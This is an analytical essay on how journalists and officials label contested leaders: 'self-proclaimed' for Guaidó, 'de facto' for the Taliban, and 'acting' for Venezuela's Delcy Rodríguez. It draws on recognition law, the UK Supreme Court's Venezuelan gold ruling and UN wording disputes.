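| Washington Free Beacon | "interim president" | "socialist dictator" |
| Inter-American Dialogue | made a "proclamation that he is interim president" | "dictator" |
| NPR | "opposition leader" | "sitting leader" |
| CNN, quoted by the Washington Free Beacon | "self-declared interim president" | "embattled Venezuelan President" |
| Common Dreams | "Washington-backed self-appointed president" | "democratically elected" |

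CNN's pair is the least obvious. It hedged Guaidó's title, while "embattled" left Maduro's intact, although both titles were in dispute.

### How the labels changed as his prospects faded

In July 2019 FAIR, a left-wing American media-watch group, argued that journalists were giving Guaidó lesser titles as his chances of taking power shrank. A failed military uprising on 30 April had shown that little of the army would follow him. FAIR's best evidence was ABC News, which called him "interim president" on 3 and 5 May, often without "self-proclaimed", and "opposition leader" on 26 June and 5 July.

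FAIR's evidence for a general shift is thin. It gives dated examples of both labels only for ABC. Much of the press had never used the stronger label for Guaidó. In March, when his prospects still looked good, the Free Beacon had already found "opposition leader" at Reuters, CBS News, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and NPR.

The criticism holds for ABC. In July, Guaidó still claimed the office, citing the same article, and dozens of states still recognised him. He had never had effective control. His chances of winning had changed, but a title shouldn't depend on that.

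Governments also changed their labels at different times. After the National Assembly election of December 2020, the European Union stopped calling Juan Guaidó president and began calling him a "privileged interlocutor", according to AL DÍA News. That phrase describes the EU's dealings with him without naming an office. The United States was still calling him "interim president" in January 2022.

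### Does "self-proclaimed" editorialise?

The argument that it does has five steps.

1. Guaidó announced his own presidency, so the adjective is true of the act.
2. He gave a legal basis, Article 233, and the elected legislature had declared Maduro illegitimate.
3. Dozens of governments recognised him within weeks.
4. The adjective omits the legal basis and the recognition, and readers infer that he had neither.
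5. This false impression helps Maduro, so a writer who uses the adjective takes a side while appearing only to report.

Some of Guaidó's supporters would deny that he announced his own presidency, because they think the constitution made him president. Global Voices quotes the constitutional lawyer José Ignacio Hernández, who wrote that Guaidó's oath ratified a duty Article 233 had already imposed on him, because Venezuela had no elected president. But such wording was not a slur, since Guaidó's allies used it too. Abrams, who wanted Maduro gone, praised Guaidó and the assembly for "declaring Guaido interim president", and the Inter-American Dialogue wrote of his "proclamation".

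The argument depends mostly on the inference that Guaidó had no legal basis or recognition. Oxford's phrase "without the agreement or permission of other people" supports that inference, as does Britannica's definition, which adds that the claimant usually has no reason or proof that would persuade others. But dictionary definitions are weaker evidence than an experiment with readers would be. The rest of an article can also correct the impression. CNN's report later said that most Western countries recognised Guaidó, though someone who saw only the headline, which called him "opposition leader", would have missed that.

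Defenders of "self-proclaimed" reply that readers need the term because no election or court had made Guaidó president. George Ciccariello-Maher made this argument in The Nation's *Venezuela*. Voters had elected Guaidó to the legislature, and he became its head through an informal power-sharing agreement among opposition parties. Article 233 of the constitution applies when a president abandons the office, but Maduro had not done so. Only the Supreme Court, Ciccariello-Maher argued, can disqualify a sitting president. Foreign governments can decide whom to deal with, but they can't fill a vacancy under Venezuelan law.

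His point about the court is weaker than his point about the desk. According to Global Voices' summary, Article 233 lists removal by the Supreme Court and abandonment of the post as separate grounds, so the opposition didn't need a court ruling to invoke abandonment. But it did need to treat a man who was governing as having abandoned his post. It argued that the 2018 election was void, so nobody had lawfully held the presidency since the old term ended on 10 January. Even a reader who considers the election a sham could think this stretches the word "abandonment".

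The article also required the interim president to call new elections within 30 days. Moon of Alabama (2019), a blog hostile to American policy, reproduced an exchange from 15 March in which a reporter asked Abrams about the deadline. Abrams answered that the National Assembly had dealt with it in a resolution. On the opposition's reading, the 30 days would start only when Maduro left. The election never took place, which made the legal basis harder to defend each year.

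The reply shows that a writer shouldn't call Guaidó "interim president" without a hedge. That wording fails the acceptance test because Maduro's supporters denied that he held any such post. But the reply doesn't justify "self-proclaimed", which narrowly passes the acceptance test but fails the suggestion test because it implies that nobody agreed with him. The adjective also doesn't tell readers that he had never stood for president, so the writer should state that directly if it is the important fact.

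CNN's pairing of "self-declared" with "embattled" also does badly on the reversal test. An editor could defend it by arguing that Maduro had control and Guaidó didn't, but then the article should have mentioned who commanded the army.

"Opposition leader" was often the safest short label for Guaidó, since almost everyone agreed that he led the opposition. It fails when the story depends on powers that an opposition leader doesn't have. In March, Abrams told reporters that Guaidó had appointed a new board for Citgo and would get control of some Venezuelan government accounts in the United States. Readers would wonder how an opposition leader could appoint the board of a state-owned oil company, so that report needed to mention his claim to the presidency and the American recognition of it.

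### Three harder cases

If a candidate claims victory as the polls close, before anyone has counted a vote, "self-declared winner" works well. It correctly implies that the claim rests on the candidate's word alone, since no official has certified a result. The same term fits a rival who makes the same claim an hour later. Once officials publish results, the writer should report the count instead, and "self-declared" would be unfair to a candidate whose win the count confirmed. "Self-declared president" would be wrong from the start, because even a genuine winner has to wait for the inauguration.

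A coup leader who names himself president poses the opposite problem. Jean-Bédel Bokassa, the army chief of the Central African Republic, overthrew its president at the start of 1966 and took the post himself. "Self-proclaimed president" is true of him, but it makes him sound like a pretender even though soldiers and ministries were obeying him. It also groups him with Guaidó, who had the backing of a legislature and dozens of states but no army. Adding "who seized power in a coup" would tell readers how Bokassa got the job. His supporters might prefer a word other than "coup", but they could hardly deny that the army put him there.

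Chinese state media routinely put quotation marks around the titles of Taiwan's officials, as in Taiwan's "president" or "foreign minister". Beijing claims the island as part of China and holds that a part of China can't have its own president. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, won an election in January 2024 and commands the armed forces and the ministries. About a dozen states recognise his government.

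The quotation marks are hard to judge by the acceptance test, because they assert nothing that a reader could accept or deny. They clearly fail the suggestion test. A reader who knew nothing of the dispute might conclude that Lai had rigged his election or was impersonating somebody, but Beijing objects to the existence of a Taiwanese state and would object to any winner. Those outlets also wouldn't put a Chinese minister's title in quotation marks just because Taipei disputed Beijing's authority. A writer who wants readers to know about the dispute can call Lai "president of Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory". Beijing would still object to the title, but readers would learn why.

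### When "who declared himself president" works better

A clause with a verb and a date avoids several of these problems. "Guaidó, who declared himself interim president on 23 January 2019" reports an event, so readers have less reason to take it as a description of his character. The date is informative too. Warren Bratter, the other letter-writer in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that Guaidó chose the anniversary of the 1958 uprising that ended the dictatorship of Marcos Pérez Jiménez.

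The clause can also include details that the adjective leaves out. In a news summary, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described Guaidó as the opposition leader "who declared himself interim president", and mentioned in the same clause that Washington and dozens of other governments supported him. Adding "citing Article 233" would let the sentence cover his claim, his legal argument and his recognition, and a supporter of either Guaidó or Maduro could accept it.

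Mentioning only a leader's foreign recognition can bias a sentence in the leader's favour. DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, introduced Guaidó in *RT and Sputnik Spin Narrative on Guaidó's Attempt to Take Power* (2019) as an opposition leader "recognized by more than 50 countries as the country's interim president". That is accurate, but readers may assume that fifty countries are a majority. A writer with space should add that most states had not recognised him, or that Maduro kept control of the army.

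"Self-declared" is good enough when nobody but the claimant supports the claim, as with the founder of a micronation who calls himself a prince. But writers tend to use the "self-" words for any claim that lacks wide recognition, however it began. A press example on Dictionary.com calls Somaliland a "self-proclaimed republic" in the same sentence that reports that Israel has recognized it. The United States proclaimed its own independence in 1776 and nobody calls it self-proclaimed, so in practice the adjective indicates how widely other states accept the claim. A writer who means that should say how many states recognize the claim.

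The dated clause also stays accurate for longer. The statement that Guaidó declared himself president in January 2019 was still true after opposition lawmakers dissolved his interim government, whereas "self-declared president" would have implied that he was still claiming the office.

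## “De facto”: holding power without recognised title

Journalists and diplomats use "de facto", which lawyers contrast with "de jure", for people who run a country without a title that others accept. "De facto president" would have suited Jean-Bédel Bokassa after his coup better than "self-proclaimed president".

Calling the Taliban "Afghanistan's de facto authorities" means that they govern Afghanistan, which a reporter can check by finding out who collects customs duties and whose orders the police follow. It also means that somebody withholds the full title from them, without specifying whether that is the writer, the writer's government, the United Nations or most of the world's states. Russia recognises the Taliban government, so a Russian diplomat and a French one could agree on every fact about Kabul and still disagree about whether to use "de facto".

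Lawyers have added further meanings. In *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021), a case about Venezuelan gold, the UK Supreme Court cited six listed by the international lawyer Stefan Talmon. In the first, a de facto government is one that controls the people and the territory. In the second, it is unconstitutional. In the next three, it meets only some of the legal conditions for a government, lacks sovereign authority, or holds territory as rebels or an occupying army do. In the last, the phrase is an accusation that the government is illegal under international law. Most readers will take the phrase in one of the first two senses, but a writer on legal matters should state which sense they mean.

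### How states recognise governments

States recognise other states as well as governments. Recognising a state means accepting that it exists as one, whoever governs it. A coup normally raises only the question of who governs. The government that ran Afghanistan until 2021 has gone, but the state is still a party to human rights treaties, as UNAMA, the UN's mission there, points out.

Until 1980, Britain announced whether it recognised a new government after an unconstitutional change of power. Herbert Morrison, the foreign secretary, told Parliament in 1951 that a regime qualified as the de facto government if it had effective control of most of the country and seemed likely to keep it. To qualify as the de jure government, it also had to be firmly established. Recognition was not supposed to depend on whether Britain approved of the regime.

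Neither condition involves elections or constitutions. By Morrison's standard, a junta could become the de jure government just by lasting long enough. An English judge, Lord Justice Warrington, had used the terms differently in a 1921 case about property that the Soviet government had seized. He called a government de jure if the speaker thought it ought to hold power, even if it had lost it, and de facto if it actually held power, rightfully or not. Warrington's sense is closer to everyday usage and lets two rivals hold the two titles at once. Britain used the terms that way when Italy occupied Ethiopia in the 1930s, treating the Italians as the de facto authority and Emperor Haile Selassie as the de jure one.

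Lord Carrington, a later foreign secretary, ended the announcements in 1980. He told Parliament that people had mistaken recognition for approval, and that calling it a neutral formality had not been enough when a regime abused human rights. Many allies already had a policy of not recognising governments. From then on, Britain would leave others to infer its view from its dealings with a new regime. It has made exceptions, as in July 2011, when it recognised the rebels' National Transitional Council as the "sole governmental authority in Libya" while Muammar Gaddafi still held Tripoli.

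Because of this policy, a foreign ministry's silence is weak evidence that it has refused recognition. A writer who finds no British statement recognising a new military government shouldn't report a refusal, because Britain may simply be following its usual practice.

### Venezuela's gold in the English courts

Venezuela deposited 31 tons of gold with the Bank of England in 2008, according to *Why Venezuela can’t access $4 billion in gold* (Padinger, 2026). By the time the dispute reached the Supreme Court, the gold was worth about $1.95 billion, and two boards claimed to speak for Venezuela's central bank. Nicolás Maduro had appointed the head of one, and Juan Guaidó had appointed the other. The boards gave conflicting instructions, so the Bank of England asked a court which one to obey. They were also fighting over about $120 million that Deutsche Bank owed the central bank from a gold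 swap.

The answer depended on a statement by Jeremy Hunt, then foreign secretary, on 4 February 2019. He announced that Britain "now recognises Juan Guaidó as the constitutional interim President of Venezuela", until credible presidential elections could take place. He also condemned the "illegitimate, kleptocratic Maduro regime". Hunt used neither "de facto" nor "de jure", and he didn't expressly withdraw recognition from Maduro. When a judge wrote to the Foreign Office in 2020 to ask whom Britain recognised as head of state and as head of government, an official replied by quoting Hunt's statement.

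Three courts then interpreted it:

- In July 2020, Mr Justice Teare in the Commercial Court held that Britain recognised Guaidó as head of state and that the courts had to accept this.
- In October 2020, the Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Males thought Britain had recognised Guaidó as the person *entitled* to be president, which was Warrington's sense of de jure. This left open the possibility that Britain still recognised Maduro as the president in fact. Males noted that Britain had kept an ambassador in Caracas and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative in London. He wanted the Foreign Office to clarify its position.
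- In December 2021, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading. Britain had recognised one president, which necessarily meant that it did not recognise the other "for any purpose".

The Supreme Court relied on the *one voice* principle, under which British courts accept the government's word on whom it recognises. Lord Lloyd-Jones, who wrote the judgment, found Hunt's statement clear, so the Court of Appeal should not have used the ambassador or other outside evidence to make it ambiguous. He also held that British courts cannot infer recognition from the government's conduct. When there is no official statement, they must investigate who carries out the functions of government. The Foreign Secretary had removed any remaining doubt by telling the court that Britain no longer recognised Maduro as head of state, "whether de facto or de jure".

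The Maduro Board had argued in writing that only the difference between de facto and de jure recognition saved Britain's position from "absurdity", since Britain accepted that Venezuela was a functioning state under somebody's control. The argument makes sense as a description of who held power in Caracas, but it failed in court because the judges were deciding whom Britain recognised. Neither lower court had made a finding about who controlled Venezuela. Even Guaidó's side accepted that Maduro's had at least some effective control, though it disputed how much.

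Twenty Essex, a London barristers' chambers, concluded that the ruling had made the distinction obsolete. Lloyd-Jones more cautiously wrote that he doubted it still had a useful role in British courts. His ruling didn't cover ordinary English, so a reporter could still have called Maduro Venezuela's "de facto president" in 2021 to convey that the army and ministries obeyed him. But "Britain's de facto recognition of Maduro" would have been false.

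The Supreme Court left open who could move the gold. It sent back the question of what effect to give the Venezuelan court rulings against Guaidó's appointments, but told the lower court to disregard any that depended on his not being president. The High Court ruled against Maduro's side in July 2022, according to JURIST's *UK High Court rules disputed Venezuela President Maduro cannot access gold* (2022).

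After the American raid of January 2026, Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper told Parliament that Britain still would not recognise the leadership in Caracas, according to City AM's *Future of Bank of England’s Venezuelan gold back in spotlight*. Delcy Rodríguez asked King Charles III for the gold held at the Bank in July to help pay for earthquake relief, and she was still demanding it in late October. Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez sube el tono* (2026) reports that the two countries announced in September that they would appoint ambassadors. That may be a step towards recognition, but it isn't proof, since Britain kept an ambassador in Caracas for two years after it stopped recognising Maduro.

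### What the UN and the EU's asylum agency call the Taliban

UNAMA usually calls the Taliban administration the "de facto authorities". It also applies the adjective to individual institutions, such as the "de facto Supreme Court". Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) puts "de facto security forces" in quotation marks. People who run courts and prisons have duties to prisoners whether or not any foreign government recognises them, and the wording lets the mission assign responsibility without treating the Taliban as a recognised government. In a statement about complaints against officials, for example, UNAMA called accountability "a legal obligation of the de facto authorities".

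The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) has a written rule for using "de facto" in its reports on Afghanistan. EUAA's *Terminology* (2026) explains that the term is used because of the lack of international recognition, and it also covers cases where "Taliban" is the better word.

| Who or what the report refers to | What the agency writes |
|---|---|
| A person or body clearly working under the Taliban government | De facto authorities or de facto officials |
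| The Taliban movement | Taliban |
| "Taliban" in a source that does not make clear which is meant | Taliban |
| Hibatullah Akhundzada, who heads both | Taliban Supreme Leader |
| Lower-level staff, including those who returned to work after the takeover | No routine "de facto" label; the context explains their role |
| The administration the Taliban overthrew | Islamic Republic of Afghanistan, or the former government |

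The rule separates the movement from the government, which is useful because they can act separately. If a Taliban fighter beats someone at a wedding, a reader needs to know whether he was on duty as a policeman. "De facto authorities" would imply that he was. When the evidence doesn't show whether he was on duty, the agency uses "Taliban", which claims less. The rule also avoids implying that a nurse who returned to her old hospital is a Taliban official.

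UN Security Council members disputed the phrase "de facto authorities" in June 2026, while negotiating the renewal of UNAMA's mandate. According to Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* (2026), France, Britain and the United States were apparently worried that the phrase could confer legitimacy on the Taliban or imply some recognition. China and Russia maintained that it accurately described the situation in Afghanistan. China, which drafted the text, apparently began with "de facto authorities" and later changed it to "relevant authorities".

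In its final resolution, the UN Security Council (2026) tells UNAMA to consult Afghan political actors, "in particular the relevant authorities". A reader unfamiliar with the negotiations could not tell from that phrase that the Taliban govern the country. The new wording didn't spread far. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the vote using "de facto authorities", and China's representative spoke of "the Afghan government" in the meeting itself, according to the UN transcript. UNAMA's human rights page, which lists a report from October 2026, still uses "de facto authorities".

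### What Russia's recognition changed

Russia recognised the Taliban government in July 2025, but this did not change who controlled Kabul or bind any other state. "De facto" therefore remained as accurate as before for most writers outside Russia.

The explanation that writers often attach to the term did become false. "The de facto authorities, whom no state recognises" was accurate until that July and now needs to read "whom only Russia recognises". The EUAA's explanation, that the Taliban-led government "has not been internationally recognised", is now imprecise for the same reason. The agency probably means that most states withhold recognition, and it would do better to say so.

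No fixed number of recognitions would make "de facto" the wrong term. An exchange of ambassadors is not a reliable sign of recognition either. IANS's *Diplomatic outreach to Taliban grows, but global recognition remains elusive* (2026) reports that ambassadors from China, Uzbekistan, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Belarus had presented credentials in Kabul by November 2026, although none of the five countries had formally recognised the government. For a writer who follows UN usage, a clearer sign would be the UN accepting a Taliban representative in Afghanistan's seat. If that happened while many states still objected, "de facto" would hide more than it explained, and the writer should report the disagreement.

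Russia's position at the Security Council suggests that not everyone hears "de facto" as an insult. Russia, the only state that had recognised the Taliban government, defended the term, while three states that had not recognised the government objected to it. We would expect the opposite if the term mainly implied that the Taliban had no right to govern.

### Hard cases

A hedge for a leader who controls only part of a country should name that part. In 2020, Khalifa Haftar's forces held eastern Libya while the UN-backed Government of National Accord was based in Tripoli. "Libya's de facto leader" would have exaggerated Haftar's reach and implied that the Tripoli government controlled nothing. "Haftar, whose forces control eastern Libya" is accurate. In a story about who issues permits there, "the de facto authorities in the east" also works. Morrison's 1951 conditions support this caution,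 because even de facto recognition as a country's government required control of most of its territory.

"De facto leader" has a different meaning when a ruler governs through a nominal office-holder. From 2016 to 2021, reporters called Aung San Suu Kyi the de facto leader of Myanmar. The constitution barred her from the presidency, so an ally held it while she led the government as state counsellor. Reporters meant that she was in charge rather than the president, not that other countries refused to recognise Myanmar's government.

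In Afghanistan, both meanings of "de facto" apply to the same man. CIA's *Afghanistan* (2026), a list of the country's leaders, puts Akhundzada at the top as "Overall Taliban Leader", above Hassan Akhund, the acting prime minister. If a newspaper calls Akhundzada "Afghanistan's de facto leader", a reader can't tell whether it means that few states recognise his government or that he holds more power than the prime minister, because both are true. The EUAA's "Taliban Supreme Leader" avoids the ambiguity by giving his position in the movement.

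The third case is a leader whom many states recognise and many do not. Calling Maduro "de facto president" in 2019 would have been right about his control, but readers would probably have inferred that he had no legal claim. His supporters and the governments that still recognised him would have rejected that. Calling Guaidó "de facto president" would have been worse, because he lacked the control that the term refers to. When recognition is that divided, the writer should state the split and who holds power, as in "Maduro, who commands the army but whom more than fifty states no longer recognise". The term fits the Taliban better because almost no state recognises them.

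### Objections to the term

Some critics think "de facto" lends a regime legitimacy. Nasir Andisha, a diplomat appointed by Afghanistan's overthrown republic, welcomed the change to "relevant authorities" in June. According to Afghanistan International, he argued that it deprived the Taliban of the gradual legal legitimacy they were seeking. Carrington's experience partly supports this worry, since people did mistake recognition for approval. But calling a regime "de facto" does not by itself amount to recognising it, and British officials use the term freely. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026), published four months before the dispute at the UN, calls the Taliban the "de facto state authorities".

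The apparent inconsistency reflects the two documents' different purposes. The Home Office guidance helps officials decide asylum claims. They need to know who is in power, because someone who fears the people running the state can't easily ask that state for protection. A Security Council resolution is a joint statement by governments, so its wording can more plausibly look like a concession. The objection is therefore reasonable for resolutions and treaties, but much weaker for news reports or reference works.

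Taliban officials might make the opposite complaint, that "de facto" denies them legitimacy. They regard themselves as Afghanistan's government, and the phrase "de facto authorities" leaves out that word. They can agree with the term's first claim, that they govern, so it passes the acceptance test, but they would reject the implication that they have no right to. The term is still a fair hedge in a report about recognition or legal authority. In a report about a flood in Herat, a writer can use "Taliban officials" to identify the people involved without raising the question of legitimacy.

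Both complaints can be right because the critics compare the term with different alternatives. It sounds like a promotion next to "the Taliban" and a demotion next to "the Afghan government". The term's effect also changes over time. Erica Gaston, who worked on a UN-mandated team on Afghanistan, says in AFP's *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban builds diplomacy despite lack of recognition* (2026) that more and more countries accept Taliban rule as a reality, even if they don't like it. As that continues, the fact of control becomes less newsworthy, and the phrase will mostly remind readers that recognition is missing.

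The objection that general readers may not know the phrase is the hardest to answer. Dawn's *UN records hundreds of killings and rights violations by Taliban* quoted UNAMA's "de facto authorities" and then explained that the term refers to the Taliban administration. One newspaper's decision doesn't show how many people would have been confused, but the phrase can be unclear even to readers who know Latin, because it doesn't name the Taliban. Someone who meets "the de facto authorities" in the middle of a long article, or in a paragraph copied from one, has to work out who they are.

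Specialists can keep the short form, since readers of an asylum report see it defined at the start and can use the distinction. For everyone else, "the Taliban, who govern Afghanistan but whom only Russia recognises" gives the same information in plain English. It also shows whose recognition is missing, and an editor can easily see what to change when another country recognises the government.

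## “Acting”, “interim” and “caretaker”

Rulers rarely describe themselves as "de facto" or "self-declared", but many call themselves "acting". Taliban ministers did so for almost four years, and Delcy Rodríguez took her oath as Venezuela's acting president. When the word is part of an official title, a writer can repeat it without judging whether the holder deserves the post. Once the officials drop the word, a writer who still uses it is no longer just reporting their title.

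### Four words for a temporary post

An *acting* office-holder exercises the powers of a post that belongs to someone else or that nobody has filled. A deputy who covers for a sick minister is the acting minister. An *interim* office-holder serves between one regular holder and the next. A *caretaker* government has usually lost its majority or reached an election, and stays in office to handle routine business. By convention, it leaves major decisions to its successor. A *transitional* government is meant to replace one political system with another, typically by drafting a constitution and holding a first election.

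"Acting", "interim" and "caretaker" all imply that somebody with authority made the appointment and that it will end, whereas "de facto" implies neither. A critic who thinks a leader has no right to govern may therefore find "acting" too generous, even though it seems to express a reservation about the leader's status.

Journalists often treat "acting" and "interim" as synonyms. Rodríguez's Spanish title, *presidenta encargada* (literally "president in charge"), has no exact English equivalent. The Rio Times called her "acting president" in November, in *Venezuela’s Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026), and "interim president" two weeks later. Diario de Pernambuco also used "interim", in Portuguese, in *Presidente interina da Venezuela anuncia concessão de indultos* (2026). The difference matters a little more in her case than in most, because "interim" leads readers to expect a new president,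 while "acting" suggests the old one may return.

### The Taliban's acting ministers

When the Taliban announced their cabinet in September 2021, they called its members "acting" ministers. Their spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, said in June 2025 that they had kept the word for political reasons, according to Afghanistan International's *Taliban Leader Removes ‘Acting’ Designation From All Government Posts* (2025). Ministers elsewhere are usually "acting" because of a rule about who may appoint them or how long they may serve. The Taliban had no constitution that set a term for the cabinet, so the title had no legal time limit.

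In a message on 15 August 2025, the fourth anniversary of the Taliban takeover, Hibatullah Akhundzada ordered all ministers and cabinet members to stop using the word "acting" and urged officials to serve the Sharia system. The order also covered "interim" and "caretaker", according to The Diplomat's *Taliban Officials Are No Longer ‘Acting’*.

That commentary argues that the order ended hopes of a transition. While ministers were "acting", people could believe that something else would follow. Foreign advocates of engagement asked for patience, and former officials in exile, mostly in Turkey, waited for a national dialogue that might bring them back. Some families inside Afghanistan told their children to hold on. The commentary argues that by dropping the word, the Taliban told all of them that no constitution, parliament or election was coming.

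The argument is plausible, but it is inferred from a short order that Afghanistan International quotes without any mention of a transition. The Diplomat also maintains that the talk of a temporary government was a fiction from the start. If so, the order changed only how the Taliban described their plans. The Taliban's record supports this. During the supposedly temporary years, they barred girls from school beyond the sixth grade, closed universities to women and banned most female employment, all decisions that a real caretaker government would have left to its successor.

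Some outside lists kept the old title. The CIA page of Afghan leaders, last updated on 2 February 2026, marks all 13 officials below Akhundzada as "(Acting)", five and a half months after his order. The page opens with a note that the United States does not recognize "the caretaker Taliban government". The agency may have kept these words to signal non-recognition, or nobody may have edited the entries. "Acting" is a poor signal of non-recognition, because it implies that someone with the authority to do so appointed these men temporarily.

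### Rodríguez's mandate

Hours after the American raid of 3 January 2026, the constitutional chamber of Venezuela's Supreme Court ordered Rodríguez to exercise all the powers of the presidency "en condición de encargada", or in an acting capacity (Tribunal Supremo de Justicia, 2026). Official publicity adopted the term, and a government press release from 29 January, reproduced in the national statistics institute's *RESUMEN NOTAS ENERO 2026* (INE, 2026), shortened it to "Presidenta (E)".

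The judges based the order on Maduro's "forced absence". Venezuela's constitution has no such category, as Caracas Chronicles' *What the Venezuelan Constitution Says When the President is Absent* (2026) explains. It provides for two kinds of absence:

- If the absence is temporary, it counts as permanent under Article 234 once the vice-president's 90 days, or 180 with an extension, have run out.
- If the absence is permanent and begins in the first four years of a term, Article 233 requires an election within 30 days. Maduro was less than a year into his.

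The court expressly left the final legal classification of the absence to later proceedings. It set no end date, and it cited Article 234 without applying its deadlines. Michigan Public (2026) mistakenly reported that the court had declared the absence "temporary", an understandable error because the judges did write that Maduro was temporarily unable to do his job. I-CONnect's *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela After Maduro*, a commentary on a constitutional law blog, treats the ruling as a way around the constitution's rules on vacancies.

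Delcy Rodríguez's first 90 days as acting president ended on 3 April. Three days later, lawmakers had taken no public vote to extend her term, according to WLRN's *Venezuela’s Delcy Rodríguez remains acting president after her initial 90-day appointment expired* (2026). They still hadn't debated an extension by 24 April, when Latin America Reports published *Delcy Rodríguez’s term as acting president has expired*. Caracas Chronicles interpreted a missed extension to mean that Venezuela had to hold an election by early May. News agencies instead counted the full 180 days, to 3 July. Their count favours Rodríguez, because it assumes an extension that the Assembly had not publicly approved when the first period ended.

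The July deadline fell nine days after two earthquakes that killed thousands of people. Officials did not immediately comment on what would happen next, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallout from Venezuela's earthquakes turns political as opposition leader seeks return* (2026). The Assembly could have triggered an election by declaring the presidency permanently vacant, but Rodríguez's party controlled the Assembly.

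### "Just president"

A few days after the deadline, the information ministry stopped writing *encargada* and called Rodríguez simply "president". In *Presidenta a secas* (roughly, "just president"), a CNN analysis of 22 July, Zegarra reported that the foreign ministry and Rodríguez's brother Jorge, who heads the Assembly, made the same change that month. Rodríguez's own social media accounts and some statements from the presidency still used *encargada*. The government did not answer CNN's question about the change.

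Zegarra asked two Venezuelan political scientists what the change meant. John Magdaleno thought the government was signalling that the ruling coalition accepted her staying on. Carmen Arteaga thought it was abandoning the idea of Maduro's return for good. Both explanations fit, because "acting" had suggested that her term would end and had kept the office open for Maduro, whom the court's order still treated as president.

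The change was incomplete even in December. When Rodríguez presented her recovery plan on 1 December, Últimas Noticias' *Jorge Rodríguez al recibir a la presidenta en la AN* (2026) called her "president of the Republic" but quoted her brother calling her *presidenta encargada*. Two days later the presidential press office used the full title without *encargada* in a text that the ruling party, the PSUV, published as *Presidenta Delcy Rodríguez dirige un mensaje al pueblo de Venezuela* (2026). Foreign outlets mostly kept a qualifier. Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026) used *encargada*, *interina* and plain "president".

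Her legal position was no clearer by then. MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reported that on 29 October she promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but gave no date. When a writer for The New Yorker suggested in November that she would now be the one to stand for election, she answered, "I don't know", according to The Rio Times.

The Assembly had also failed to classify Maduro's absence, and Rodríguez had appointed no vice-president. When she flew to Turkey for a climate summit in November, it was unclear who was in charge at home, according to Caraota Digital's *¿Quién se queda a cargo en ausencia de Delcy Rodríguez?*. Alí Daniels, a lawyer who directs the watchdog Acceso a la Justicia, told the outlet that whoever held power in Venezuela had no constitutional basis for it.

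### What Washington called her

American officials recognised Rodríguez without endorsing the way she came to power. In its March letter, the State Department said the United States was recognising her to help bring about a transition to an elected government. The constitutional lawyer José Ignacio Hernández called this "a conditional recognition, but recognition nonetheless" (Yapur and Itriago, *Delcy Rodríguez recognized as 'sole' Venezuela leader by US in court*). The United States lifted its sanctions on her around the start of April (Euronews, 2026).

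The recognition helped Rodríguez in a Florida lawsuit. Three Americans formerly imprisoned in Venezuela sued her, Maduro and other officials, alleging torture. On 20 July the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the claims against her, citing a State Department letter that called her "President Rodríguez". CNN's *El Gobierno de Trump pide a una corte que desestime cargos* (2026) and El Universal's *Gobierno de EU pide a fiscalía dar inmunidad a presidenta interina* date the letter to 11 July. *Why the Trump administration wants to grant immunity to Venezuelan acting President* (Briceño, 2026) gives 11 June, probably by mistake.

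The Spanish reports of the letter call Rodríguez *jefa de Estado en funciones*, which can mean either "sitting" or "acting" head of state. "Sitting" is more likely, since the letter argued that she was immune from the suit for as long as she held office. Translating the phrase as "acting" could add a hedge that the State Department hadn't used. Rob Howse, a law professor at New York University, used both words when he told Briceño that she would have immunity as "a sitting acting head of state".

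In September, Donald Trump met Rodríguez at a reception in the United States. Natalia Molano, the State Department's Spanish-language spokeswoman, said that the meeting was not meant to give Rodríguez legitimacy and that Venezuelans had not elected her, according to EFE's *EE. UU. descarta que reunión entre Trump y Rodríguez legitime al gobierno* (2026). Molano's statement is consistent with the immunity request, since a state can recognise a leader whom nobody elected. A writer can report both, but shouldn't use the immunity request as evidence that Washington considered Rodríguez more than a temporary president.

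### Keeping the word or dropping it

When officials drop "acting" from their titles, a writer who keeps the word asserts that the appointment is still temporary, while one who drops it accepts the officials' claim to hold the post outright. Most readers won't notice either choice, because the sentence is usually about something else.

There are three ways to choose a title after such a change.

| Option | Taliban foreign minister after August 2025 | Rodríguez after July 2026 | Main weakness |
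|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the official style | "Foreign minister" | "President" in ministry texts, "acting president" in some others | Officials choose the style to suit themselves |
| Follow the legal basis | No answer, because no law set a term | "Acting president" under the court's order; no valid title on Daniels's view | The writer has to settle a legal dispute |
| Date the title | "Named acting foreign minister in 2021" | "Sworn in as acting president in January 2026" | Longer, and silent about the present |

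The official style works for Afghanistan. Only the Taliban's own usage supported "acting" there, so the word had no basis once they dropped it. "The Taliban's foreign minister, Amir Khan Muttaqi" makes clear whose minister he is, and a writer can add that only Russia recognises his government if that matters to the story. An editor who keeps "acting" to withhold approval hints at a transition that neither the Taliban nor their critics in The Diplomat expect.

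The official style is less useful for Rodríguez, since the ministry and her own accounts disagreed. The legal argument for keeping "acting" is fairly strong, because the court order that put her in office used the word and by late November no election had replaced her temporary appointment with a permanent one. Her brother was still using "acting" in December.

But people on both sides have reason to object to "acting". Daniels could complain that it implies a valid mandate, and opponents who think Edmundo González won in 2024 could complain that it implies Maduro is still the rightful president. The ministry evidently no longer wanted it either. "President" would suit the ministry, but the others would object.

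Adding a date to the title avoids most of this. "Delcy Rodríguez, sworn in as acting president in January 2026" passes the acceptance test, because informed people on every side agree that she took that oath. The phrase doesn't show whether she is still in office, so a writer should usually add that she has governed since then. A story about a debt deal or a missing election date should also mention the 180-day limit. Later mentions need only her surname. In a headline or caption with no room for a date, "acting president" is still the better short form.

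These recommendations treat Kabul and Caracas differently, so they need to pass the reversal test. The same rule applies to both: a writer should keep "acting" after officials drop it only if something else supports it, such as a court order or a legal time limit. If a Venezuelan court declared Rodríguez president for the rest of Maduro's term, a writer would have to report the ruling and reconsider "acting", even if the ruling looked doubtful. "Acting" would become accurate again for Taliban ministers if the Taliban published a constitution limiting them to a temporary term.

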